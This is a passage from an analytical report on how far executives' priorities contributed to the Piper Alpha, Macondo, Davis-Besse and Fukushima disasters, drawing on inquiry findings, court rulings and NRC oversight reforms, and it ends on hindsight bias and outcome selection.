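Cullen found Occidental's senior managers "too easily satisfied" about safety, the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The clearest example is the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that tells operators which equipment is under repair. Supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*. No manager checked the system independently, even though it had broken down in a fatal accident in 1987, for which Occidental paid a fine, and a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at headquarters in 1988, before the Piper Alpha disaster.

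Managers also had reports warning that a major gas fire would be "almost impossible to fight". In a 2018 speech reported by Energy Voice, Cullen said they had been in no doubt about what an explosion would do, but had failed to accept the signs of danger. They seem to have understood how serious such an accident would be without believing it was likely.

The Loss Prevention Bulletin notes that the evidence has gaps, because little of the platform remained and none of its senior managers survived. Evidence about the role of money is even weaker. Rae, who worked on the platform, told a National Academies workshop that it usually shut down for three to six weeks in summer to test safety valves, but that in 1988 cash flow was too high for Occidental to consider stopping. Rae was recalling a decision made by people well above him.

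### What BP changed after Texas City

Tony Hayward, Browne's successor as BP's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2008 that "our intense focus on process safety continues". That year BP began replacing its safety system with the Operating Management System (OMS), which Hayward called fundamental to "safe and reliable operating activities".

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes OMS as a substantial change. Under the old system, reports to top executives had focused on personal safety. OMS required each operation to identify process hazards, keep a register of risks and of measures to reduce them, and compare its practice with company standards every year. BP said the introduction of OMS was 80% complete across the company in 2009, and gave December 2009 as the date for the Gulf of Mexico.

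The drilling unit there was further behind than this suggests. One employee told investigators that the unit had only started with OMS in 2010. Its staff planned the Macondo well using an older process from 2001 called Beyond the Best, which aimed to make drilling more efficient. It defined risk as an uncertain event that could affect "the delivery of well objectives".

The choice of process affected how staff rated a blowout. They estimated that losing control of the well would cost $1–3 million, based on comparable events in their own experience, and they were thinking of a lost hole. For a risk of that size, the process required extra precautions only "where cost beneficial", so staff accepted the risk and proposed none. According to the Oil Spill Commission's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the accident cost BP tens of billions of dollars, several thousand times the estimate. Few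 drilling engineers have seen a blowout, so cost estimates based on their own experience will nearly always be too low.

In January 2010, BP staff wrote in a draft plan for the drilling unit that nobody had overall responsibility for risk, that employees poorly understood the company's operating management system, and that many risk registers left out major hazards. Staff completed the register for the Macondo well later that month without correcting these problems. The unit was due to adopt BP's newer standard for assessing risk in June 2010, two months after the blowout.

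### Rigs that BP hired

The largest gap in the new system concerned contractors. In January 2010 BP identified blowouts as one of the two greatest major-accident risks for its drilling in the Gulf, and it classed the Deepwater Horizon as high-risk. But the company applied its process for studying such risks only to rigs it owned. It owned one drilling rig in the Gulf and hired the rest, so it left out most of its exposure.

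Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, and it had agreed with BP that Transocean's safety system would govern work on board. A five-page document was meant to reconcile that system with BP's. Its main table covered six topics, five of them about personal safety, such as fall protection and protective equipment. When BP amended the rig's contract in September 2009, it cited its own outdated safety system and didn't mention its newer Operating Management System (OMS). The amendment included some requirements on major hazards, but they were not due to take effect until September 2010, about five months after the accident.

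BP's reliance on Transocean's safety management system was reasonable in principle. A Transocean safety manager testified that a crew can't run two systems on one vessel, and a large company needs years to introduce a new system everywhere. The order in which BP introduced its own Operating Management System (OMS) is harder to defend. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OMS expressly covered wells drilled on BP's behalf and told managers to amend contracts that did not support it.

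BP's own staff were also slow to learn the new rules. On 8 March 2010 the Deepwater Horizon's crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond to a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well. BP's drilling rules, issued in 2008, required a report on any such incident, but nobody entered one in the company's reporting system. One BP supervisor at the well later said he hadn't known about the requirement. BP began training these supervisors in the rules on 14 April, six days before the blowout.

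### What BP measured and rewarded

Much as at Texas City, managers' performance contracts included injury rates, but their process-safety goals were mostly about compliance, such as completing training. The vice-president of drilling at the time of the accident told investigators that his contract contained several cost targets and no process-safety goals. Those targets cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10%, partly because oil prices had fallen. A predecessor testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, and said he had cut hundreds of millions of dollars while raising production.

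Neither man's evidence shows that anyone skipped a precaution to save money. A vice-president also told investigators that he had tried to make sure nobody pressed rig supervisors to put cost or time before safety.

BP's senior executives and directors received a quarterly report with incident data from exploration and production worldwide. It contained no targets, and no information on whether the equipment and procedures that prevent major accidents were working. The 2009 report for the Gulf of Mexico had lines for overdue inspections and for completed major-accident assessments, but no figures for either. It did record zero deaths, and zero days lost to injury among BP's employees.

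### The decisions on the well

Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas. The mud must be heavy enough to prevent a kick, an inflow of oil or gas that can grow into a blowout if the crew doesn't stop it, but not so heavy that it cracks the rock and leaks away. The crew lines the hole with steel casing and pumps cement around it to seal off the oil and gas. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed, is the last defence.

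On 9 April 2010 the drilling mud cracked the rock at Macondo. The crew sealed the cracks, and BP stopped drilling at about 5,600 metres, about 560 metres short of its target, citing "well integrity and safety". The crew then had to cement the last stretch of casing and make the well safe to leave until a cheaper rig arrived to finish the work.

BP's engineers planned much of the cement job to avoid cracking the rock again. They cleaned the well beforehand with only about 350 barrels of mud, when a full cleaning needed 2,760. They also had the cement pumped slowly and used little of it, so it reached only about 150 metres above the oil and gas, half the height BP's guidelines specified. Each choice protected the rock but made a sound seal less likely.

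The Oil Spill Commission then listed nine decisions that increased the risk. It judged that a less risky alternative was available every time.

| Decision | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers (devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole) of the preferred design | Yes | BP, on shore |
| Not waiting for a test of the cement's stability, or redesigning the mix | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore |
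| Skipping an acoustic check of the finished cement | Yes | BP, on shore |
| Separating mud from seawater with a fluid made of leftover materials | Yes | BP, on shore |
| Removing mud from the pipe above the well before setting a second cement plug | Unclear | BP, on shore |
| Planning that plug about 900 metres below the seabed | Unclear | BP, on shore, with the regulator's approval |
| Adding no other physical barrier | Yes | BP, on shore |
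| Not looking further into strange pressure readings | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
| Doing other jobs, and bypassing the tanks that reveal a kick, while replacing the mud | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine decisions on the list saved time, and therefore money, because the rig was hired. But the Commission could not say whether anyone knowingly chose a riskier option because it was cheaper. The list leaves out decisions that took extra time and reduced risk, such as stopping short of the target depth, so it can't show how often BP's team chose speed.

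The dispute over centralizers shows how the team weighed its options. With too few centralizers, the cement can leave channels through which gas escapes, and simulations by Halliburton, the cementing contractor, indicated that six would not be enough. A BP manager had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who led the well team, objected that they were the wrong type, might come loose and jam, and would take ten hours to install. BP used six, and one engineer wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine". The Commission doesn't know whether the extra centralizers would have prevented the blowout, but it criticizes BP for looking at one risk, jamming, without fully examining the others.

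### Did anyone weigh the combined risk?

The Commission found no sign that BP's engineers had formally analysed the combined effect of their choices on the cement job. BP reviewed its initial well designs carefully and had a formal process for design changes, but it typically applied neither to procedural changes made in the last days before a job. The plan for leaving the well changed repeatedly between 12 and 20 April, and the crew first saw the final version on the day of the accident. The government regulator approved the unusually deep plug in less than 90 minutes.

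A calculation with invented figures shows why the combination matters. Suppose that the cement fails in 5% of wells, that the crew misreads the test for bad cement one time in ten, that it notices gas too late one time in ten, and that the blowout preventer fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, a blowout occurs in

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or one well in 20,000. Now suppose that four shortcuts each double one of the four figures. An engineer who reviews any one of them alone will see the risk rise to 1 in 10,000, which may look tolerable. Together they raise it sixteenfold, to 1 in 1,250.

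The failures at Macondo were probably linked. BP's engineers knew that the cement job had been difficult, but they mostly didn't tell the rig crew who had to test it. On the evening of 20 April the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. Each time they closed the drill pipe the pressure climbed again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch, when it should have stayed at zero. A second pipe showed no pressure, and the supervisors never reconciled the two readings. At 8 pm they declared the test a success and went on replacing the mud with seawater. Gas reached the rig, and the first explosion came at about 9.49 pm. The blowout preventer did not seal the well, and eleven workers died.

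Engineers and supervisors made these decisions, and the Commission attributes none of them to Hayward or BP's directors in its account of the well. But it calls the root cause a failure of management. BP and Transocean had no internal procedure for the pressure test and had not formally trained anyone to interpret it. BP also either had no rule requiring staff to call shore about confusing data or did not enforce one. Executives are responsible for ensuring that such rules exist, so the criticism also applies to them, though less directly than the Texas City findings about budget cuts.

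### Executives on the rig

Executives from BP and Transocean were touring the Deepwater Horizon that day. Around the 6 pm shift change, they came into the drilling cabin while the crew was struggling with the pressure test, and at least one visitor could see there was a "little bit of a problem". Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior employee on board, stayed behind when the tour moved on. He ordered a leaking valve closed more tightly, then left the rig floor.

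That afternoon a BP supervisor had shown a visiting BP executive, Pat O'Bryan, the chart from an earlier test, and O'Bryan said things looked good. That test showed that the casing could hold pressure in, but only the evening test could show whether the cement at the bottom would keep gas out.

The visiting executives can hardly be blamed for failing to diagnose a fault that the crew had misread. The Commission describes a cabin that was becoming crowded, but does not list the tour among the likely reasons for the mistake. Surveys often treat managers who visit and take an interest as a sign of commitment, but this visit, during the most important test of the day, did not prevent the mistake.

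### Transocean's crews, five weeks earlier

In March 2010 Lloyd's Register, an inspection company, reviewed safety culture on the Deepwater Horizon for Transocean and presented its findings on the 16th. Transocean required every worker to hand in a card each day describing a safe or unsafe act. Crew members said that fear of punishment made them hesitate to write cards, that the daily quota produced pointless ones, and that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards instead of their content. A July 2010 summary for Transocean's North American division repeated some of these findings. One worker later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had seen people fired over a bad card.

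The cards were one of Transocean's two main safety tools, and the company counted them as a leading indicator. A rig could therefore score well on the indicator while its workers kept quiet. Like the observation programme at Texas City, the cards were a poor way to find major hazards, since no worker can see weak cement several kilometres down. The findings the Board cites concern reporting, so they gave Transocean little specific warning of a blowout, and the company had only five weeks to act on them.

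Transocean had a more specific warning from the North Sea. On 23 December 2009, gas entered a well beneath one of its rigs there after the crew had declared a similar pressure test a success. The crew shut the well in time, but Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. The company prepared a presentation on the lessons, and on 14 April 2010 it sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. According to Transocean, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

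### Transocean's safety bonuses

In September 2009, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that he was "not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators", because the existing ones only counted incidents. He suggested asking the heads of rigs how many jobs had started without a planning discussion, which would make them go and check. His message is unusually good evidence of what an executive believed, since he wrote it to colleagues before the accident.

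His doubts did not change how the company paid its executives. Under its 2009 plan, financial results determined 70% of the annual bonus, new rigs 10% and safety 20%. The safety part was based on the rate of recordable injuries, a score for how severe incidents could have been, and the number of dangerous dropped objects, with no separate measure of process safety.

After the disaster, Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and called that year its "best year in safety". The injury rate had improved to 0.74, from 0.85 in the first ten months of 2009. Under the formula, executives would have received 115% of the target payment for safety, but the board's pay committee set the injury-rate component to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the figure to 67.4%. If safety still counted for 20% of the bonus, this cost each executive about 9.5% of the target bonus (0.20 × (115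 − 67.4)).

The public and the press reacted angrily. Transocean's chief executive apologised, and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the 11 workers who died. The committee had taken the deaths into account, but it had to override its own formula to do so.

### How the companies replied

Hayward replied publicly in 2010 that "this was not our accident", saying that the rig, equipment, people and systems were not BP's. In *A Failure of Management*, the campaigner Rowell quotes this reply and argues that the Commission had proved Hayward wrong. Transocean did own the rig and employ its crew, but BP designed the well and directed the work, and BP's onshore staff made six of the nine decisions on the Commission's list.

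BP's own investigation conceded some points of detail, including that the team should have run the acoustic check on the cement or found equivalent evidence of its quality. BP also argued that the 15 extra centralizers may have been the right type. That argument does little to defend its management, since it would mean the team rejected them by mistake.

Transocean replied that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it happened at a later stage of work on a well and involved a different barrier. The Commission called these differences largely cosmetic. In both cases, the crew relied on a single tested barrier while replacing mud with seawater, and the barrier failed. Halliburton's laboratory had found the cement mix unstable in three tests before the job. The company said its staff had performed the last of those tests improperly, but it had not produced adequate evidence of this by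 the time the Commission reported.

### Was the whole industry at fault?

The Oil Spill Commission's *Final Report* (2011) extended blame beyond the three companies involved. In a passage that Network Rail quotes, it said the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". Its chapter on the well traces the failures to systemic weaknesses that also affected contractors serving many oil companies, and to a regulator without enough money, staff or expertise.

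Some evidence from outside Macondo supports this. Chemical Safety Board investigators found that trade associations and US regulators judged offshore safety largely by personal injuries, as BP and Transocean did (Insurance Journal, 2012). A 2012–13 audit by North Sea regulators found that companies' performance measures often tracked drilling speed and barely mentioned well control, and that penalties for delay were common. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) called for better management and safety systems across companies developing offshore oil. In *The US Chemical Safety Board's Investigation into the Macondo Disaster*, a 2016 statement on its draft report, the Board said that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf.

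The Commission's claim still goes further than its evidence on the blowout, which comes from one well. In the same chapter, the Commission presents the safety cultures of ExxonMobil and Shell, as described by their chief executives, as examples to follow. If those descriptions were accurate, the problem did not extend to every company, though chief executives are not neutral witnesses to their own companies' cultures. After Piper Alpha, the British energy secretary took the opposite view from the Commission, agreeing with an MP that the disaster was not a symptom of a badly run industry. He said Cullen had based his recommendations on the best existing practice.

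If BP's competitors were as weak as the Commission suggests, the accident is weaker evidence about BP's executives in particular. In March 2010, BP described itself as the largest operator in the Gulf, with about 30% of deepwater production. On the crude assumption that blowout risk was proportional to production, there was about a 30% chance that the next deepwater blowout would be at a BP well, whoever ran the company.

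## What did the nuclear inquiries say about executives?

Managers at Davis-Besse in Ohio and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had evidence of a serious hazard and delayed acting on it, and their regulators allowed the delay. Investigators in both countries criticised the companies' priorities. Japanese judges had to decide what particular executives should have foreseen, and have so far cleared them, most recently in 2025.

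### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and "safety culture"

In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the fundamental problems lay more with people and organisations than with equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry found that the main deficiencies were "not hardware problems, they are management problems", as quoted in Alexander's *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2004). After the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, the advisers who coined the term "safety culture" told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that formal procedures needed such a culture to support them.

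The advisers' 1991 booklet listed 143 questions for judging a plant's culture but, as Alexander points out, gave no guidance on which answers were acceptable. The advisers also assumed, without offering evidence, that good attitudes would show up in things an assessor could observe. In 1992 they revised their account of Chernobyl, the accident that had made culture a regulatory concern, and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design.

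### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Vertical tubes pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Some had cracked, and acid had been leaking onto the lid, probably for several years. In early March 2002 workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit body, acid had eaten through the lid's full thickness of about 15 cm, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than 9 mm thick. The lining was never meant to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. According to an Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head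 Degradation*, workers found the cavity by chance while repairing a cracked tube.

The NRC had been worried about such tubes since another plant found cracks in its own. It asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, believed its lid was safe. It asked to delay the inspection, which required a shutdown, until the plant stopped to refuel at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then agreed to a compromise date in mid-February.

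The extra weeks probably added little to a hole that had been growing for years. But they exposed the public to a risk that nobody had measured properly, so that the company could avoid most of the cost of an additional shutdown. Any owner selling electricity would have the same incentive. Staff also tolerated acid deposits on the lid for years, which seems to me more damaging evidence about management.

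FirstEnergy's own root-cause team asked why staff had missed the corrosion for so long. It concluded that management had made production the focus and done the minimum that regulations required, and that as a result the plant came to accept equipment in poor condition. The NRC's *Safety Culture in the ROP*, a training text, lists other causes the company identified, including repairs that dealt with symptoms and a failure to apply lessons from other plants. These findings are more credible because companies rarely write this about themselves. But FirstEnergy needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactor, so it had good reason to offer a diagnosis the regulator would accept. Blaming "management" was also convenient because it didn't name anyone.

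According to the company's account, as reported in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, people at the plant thought leaks from the tubes were improbable. They knew the tubes would crack eventually, but the plant was fairly new and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere first. This was reasonable at first, but rust and acid on the lid should have changed their minds. The NRC told FirstEnergy that its attitude had gone beyond "unlikely" to "can't happen", and called this "complete denial".

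The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, warned utilities in a confidential report, later leaked, that putting production ahead of safety could be a problem at more than one company (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay, and paid $28 million. Prosecutors charged two employees and a consultant but no senior executives, and juries convicted the two employees.

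### What the regulator missed

Because criminal inquiries into FirstEnergy were under way, GAO looked only at the NRC, and found that it should have caught the corrosion. During the refuelling stop in 2000, the NRC's resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid. Inspectors also knew that acid deposits were clogging the plant's air monitors. They didn't recognise what these signs could mean, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them.

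The NRC also rated the operator a "good performer" throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding, and operators with good ratings got fewer inspections and questions. BP's executives had made a similar mistake with their injury rate. In both cases, a reassuring record reduced the scrutiny that might have shown it was wrong.

GAO was equally critical of how the NRC agreed to the delay. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used guidance on amending licences, and it didn't explain its decision for more than a year. Its risk estimate was too low and included no analysis of uncertainty, but was still above the level the agency generally accepts.

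The staff's reasons for agreeing are disputed. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that they had acted largely out of concern for what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR, a construction magazine. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that one of the five findings was partly correct and that the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". So little was written down at the time that neither side could prove its case. According to EHS Today, an NRC task force had already blamed the regulator, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience.

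### Fukushima and the estimate of 2008

The first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood about ten metres above the sea. Their owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had cut the site down from a bluff of about 35 metres in the 1960s, which put the buildings on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached up to 15.5 metres around those reactors. It flooded emergency generators and switchgear, and three cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

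TEPCO's staff had seen a similar figure three years earlier. In 2002 a government earthquake research body judged that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, which had no record of one. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary modelled such an earthquake and got water levels of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, whose defences were designed for 5.7 metres.

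In June 2008 staff took the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and discussed a sea wall. At the end of July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first. TEPCO built nothing in the meantime. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, knew of the estimate by 2009. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting in February 2009 at which a manager mentioned that some people expected a tsunami of about 14 metres. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

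Muto later told a court that he had doubted the 2002 evaluation and wanted expert advice. But a TEPCO manager told prosecutors that the company feared the cost and having to stop the reactors. It was short of money at the time because an earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest plant. The executives denied having put off protective work.

Doubting the evaluation was fair enough, but doubt was a weak reason to do nothing. The evaluation put the chance of such an earthquake on any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly once in 530 years. International guidance for existing reactors is that severe core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Assume that a tsunami of this size would cause a meltdown. An executive who gave the evaluation only a 10% chance of being right would then face a yearly risk of

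0.10 × 1/530 = 1/5,300,

nearly twice the guideline. To stay within it, he would have had to be about 95% sure that the evaluation was wrong.

The same figures show why waiting is tempting. About 2.6 years passed between Muto's decision and the tsunami. Even if the evaluation was right, the chance of such an earthquake in that time was only about 0.5%, so almost certainly nobody would ever have asked him about the decision.

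### The parliamentary commission's verdict

Japan's parliament set up its own investigation, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented.

The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the site's level could cut off all its electricity. It attributed the accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. The nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and knew less than the companies it regulated, and TEPCO had used this relationship to weaken the rules. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane made a related point about "self-inspections" at the plant.

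The commission's most important finding for a study of executives may be that the root causes lay in organisational and regulatory systems that supported bad decisions, rather than in the competence of any individual. Kurokawa went further and blamed habits of Japanese culture, such as reluctance to question authority. That explanation is hard to test, and it fits poorly with Davis-Besse, where Americans had also failed to question what they saw.

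TEPCO at first maintained that it could not have expected a tsunami that large. In October 2012 its internal reform task force conceded that the company could have prepared better. Staff had worried that adding protection against severe accidents would alarm local people and encourage lawsuits by suggesting that the existing plant was unsafe. This motive is separate from saving money and would discourage safety spending even at a rich company.

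### The court cases

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives. A citizens' panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers brought the case in 2016. They accused Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto of professional negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. Shareholders had sued five former executives, seeking compensation for the company.

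| Date | Court | Matter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal negligence | All three acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | State's liability to evacuees | Not liable, by three judges to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' suit | Four executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, about $97 billion |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal negligence | Acquittals upheld |
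| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal negligence | Acquittals of Takekuro and Muto made final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders' suit | Payment order overturned |

Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the criminal case against him. After the June 2025 ruling, the shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

The judges disagreed mainly about how far an executive had to trust the 2002 evaluation. The criminal court reasoned that TEPCO could only have been sure of preventing the accident by stopping the reactors, and that the evaluation was not reliable enough to require that. In the shareholders' case, the district court found the evaluation credible and held that the executives should have ordered simpler measures while they waited for advice, such as making the main buildings watertight. The High Court reversed that decision in 2025, finding that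 the executives did not have enough grounds to foresee a tsunami of that kind.

An acquittal therefore doesn't contradict the commission's findings. A criminal court decides whether a particular person clearly had a duty to act, and evidence far too weak to establish that can still be enough for an engineer to conclude that the risk was above a tolerable level.

Acting on the 2008 estimate might not have prevented the accident. In the 2022 ruling on the state's liability, the majority held that a sea wall based on the estimate would not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought any sensible response would have included watertight buildings.

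### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres reached it. The plant stood on ground 14.8 metres high, but the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, leaving about 80 cm to spare. All three reactors shut down safely, and people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant.

Accounts of the plant's history credit that height to Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice-president of Tohoku Electric. He insisted on it when the company was planning the site around 1970, although some colleagues thought about 12 metres would do. At 12 metres, the ground would have been under about two metres of water. This is an unusually direct link between an executive's belief and an outcome, and it did not depend on what the operators in 2011 thought of their managers.

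Hirai's choice of ground level at Onagawa is a weaker comparison with TEPCO's executives than it looks, though. At that level, Fukushima Daiichi would still have been about 70 cm below the highest water, but the flood would have been much shallower. Hirai also had better evidence, since tsunamis had devastated the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, while Fukushima's recorded history was much quieter. He was choosing a level for an empty site, where a few extra metres are fairly cheap. The executives of 2008 were dealing with a working plant, so Hirai is better compared with the TEPCO planners who cut down the bluff in the 1960s.

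Onagawa also needed some luck. The earthquake knocked out four of its five outside power lines, a fire broke out in a turbine building, and seawater got into the basement of one reactor building and disabled some cooling equipment. TEPCO's other plant on the same coast, Fukushima Daini, had the same executives but avoided a meltdown. The tsunami was generally lower there, one power line survived, and workers laid kilometres of cable by hand to restart the cooling pumps.

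The Tokai 2 plant, further south, is a better comparison for the 2008 decision. Its owner raised a wall around the seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. The work was not quite finished in March 2011, but it kept the water away from two of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators. An operator could therefore have taken modest, fairly quick measures at the time in response to an uncertain estimate. Both plants are known because a tsunami tested them. Executives who paid for higher sites that the sea never reached go unnoticed, so it's impossible to say how common people like Hirai are.

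### What US regulators changed after 2002

In 2004 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to build safety culture into the Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency uses to inspect and grade plants. The changes took effect in 2006, and the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes further revisions after an inspection at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

Under the new system, inspectors who found a shortcoming also recorded its main cause from a list that eventually had 23 entries, such as inadequate resources or staff who pressed on in uncertain conditions. Under the rules in force from 2015, six findings with the same cause within a year counted as a "theme". A theme that persisted through three consecutive assessments became a formal issue, and if the theme continued after that, the NRC could ask the company to have its safety culture assessed.

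The routine list covers leaders only partly. It includes whether they provide enough people and equipment and whether they are seen in the plant. A second list of 12 causes, which inspectors consider only in supplemental or reactive inspections, includes whether bonuses fit the safety policy and whether the company's priorities actually put safety first. The Texas City investigators and FirstEnergy's own team faulted managers on those matters. In 2011 the NRC also published a policy statement whose nine traits of a good safety culture begin with leaders' decisions and behaviour, but an NRC booklet explains that the statement is not a regulation.

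There is some evidence that the system gave useful warnings. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) reports that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop to a worse performance grade. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event within the next year. The first result is partly circular, because inspectors' findings contribute to both the themes and the grades. The second is more persuasive, and it is consistent with the 2010 survey of US plants, in which plants with better-rated management tended to have fewer faults.

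The system has rarely led to action, however. Since 2015 plants had met the threshold for a theme 18 times, but the NRC had opened only two formal issues. The earlier threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes. The staff concluded that companies were correcting problems on their own, while some inspectors complained that the thresholds were too high for the system to be effective.

The NRC has since loosened its oversight, following a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order to reduce the burden on plants. In January 2026 the commissioners replaced the 23 causes with three broad areas (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff had argued that choosing among 23 was subjective and wasted time. One commissioner withheld approval and asked for objective ways to evaluate safety culture, warning against losing the only part of the system that captures it.

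In March the NRC approved a smaller inspection programme. Team inspections of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the overall cut in safety inspection at about 38%. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes reflect the industry's high level of safety performance, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). US plants do have a good record, but the NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer while its reactor lid was corroding.

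Fewer inspections may also weaken the safety-culture warnings, which depend on the number of findings. Under the existing rules, 20 findings related to human performance in a year make a theme. If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a plant that would have had 20 would have about 12, and so no theme, even though nothing at the plant had changed. The NRC will also document fewer minor findings. The commissioners have told staff to reconsider the thresholds, which could correct for the lower counts.

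In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh questioning whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effect of its reforms on safety. The commissioners had already ordered an assessment of those effects, which the staff aim to complete in December 2028.

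## Do the inquiries show that executives' priorities caused the disasters?

The inquiries show fairly convincingly that senior managers' decisions contributed to particular disasters. They give much weaker evidence that companies whose managers make such decisions have more disasters than others, because investigators start from a site that has already failed and rarely examine similar companies that made the same choices and had no disaster.

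The inquiries are most reliable about causes close to the physical event. The Chemical Safety Board could judge from engineering alone what a flare would have done at Texas City. It is harder to say whether other executives would have paid for one, since Amoco had decided against it before BP did.

### What investigators know that executives did not

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. An investigator who reads a refinery's files after an explosion will notice the memos about corroded pipes and skim the ones about crane hire. The site manager received them all together, without knowing which would matter. The bias affects judgments about what executives should have foreseen much more than findings about equipment, because whether a gauge is broken doesn't depend on what the investigator expects.

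Inspectors can judge the same plant very differently after an accident. In 1984, Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal in India leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. Eight months later, the company's chemical plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, recounts that US safety inspectors had declared the West Virginia plant in good working order. After the accident, they found hundreds of long-standing violations and called it "an accident waiting to happen". Most of the violations were presumably there the first time, so the earlier inspection was probably superficial. But plenty of plants with long lists of violations never have a serious accident, and inspectors have no reason to describe those plants that way.

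Davis-Besse is a harder case. Silbey, drawing on Perin's study of nuclear plants, writes that no engineer had considered that deposits from leaking nozzles could corrode the steel of a reactor vessel. Investigators still faulted the plant for not following up on relevant experience. If Perin is right, the managers were still wrong to tolerate the leaks but could hardly have foreseen the hole in the vessel.

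### Companies that cut costs and had no disaster

Researchers select on the outcome when they study only cases in which the thing they want to explain has happened. Suppose that 200 refining companies operate for ten years, ten of them have a disaster, and investigators find that eight of those ten had cut maintenance. All these figures are invented, and the last two columns show two different industries in which that finding could arise.

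| | Companies with a disaster | All companies, if most cut maintenance | All companies, if fewer cut maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut maintenance | 8 | 160 | 80 |
| Did not cut | 2 | 40 | 120 |
| Disaster rate after cuts | | 5% | 10% |
| Disaster rate without cuts | | 5% | 1.7% |

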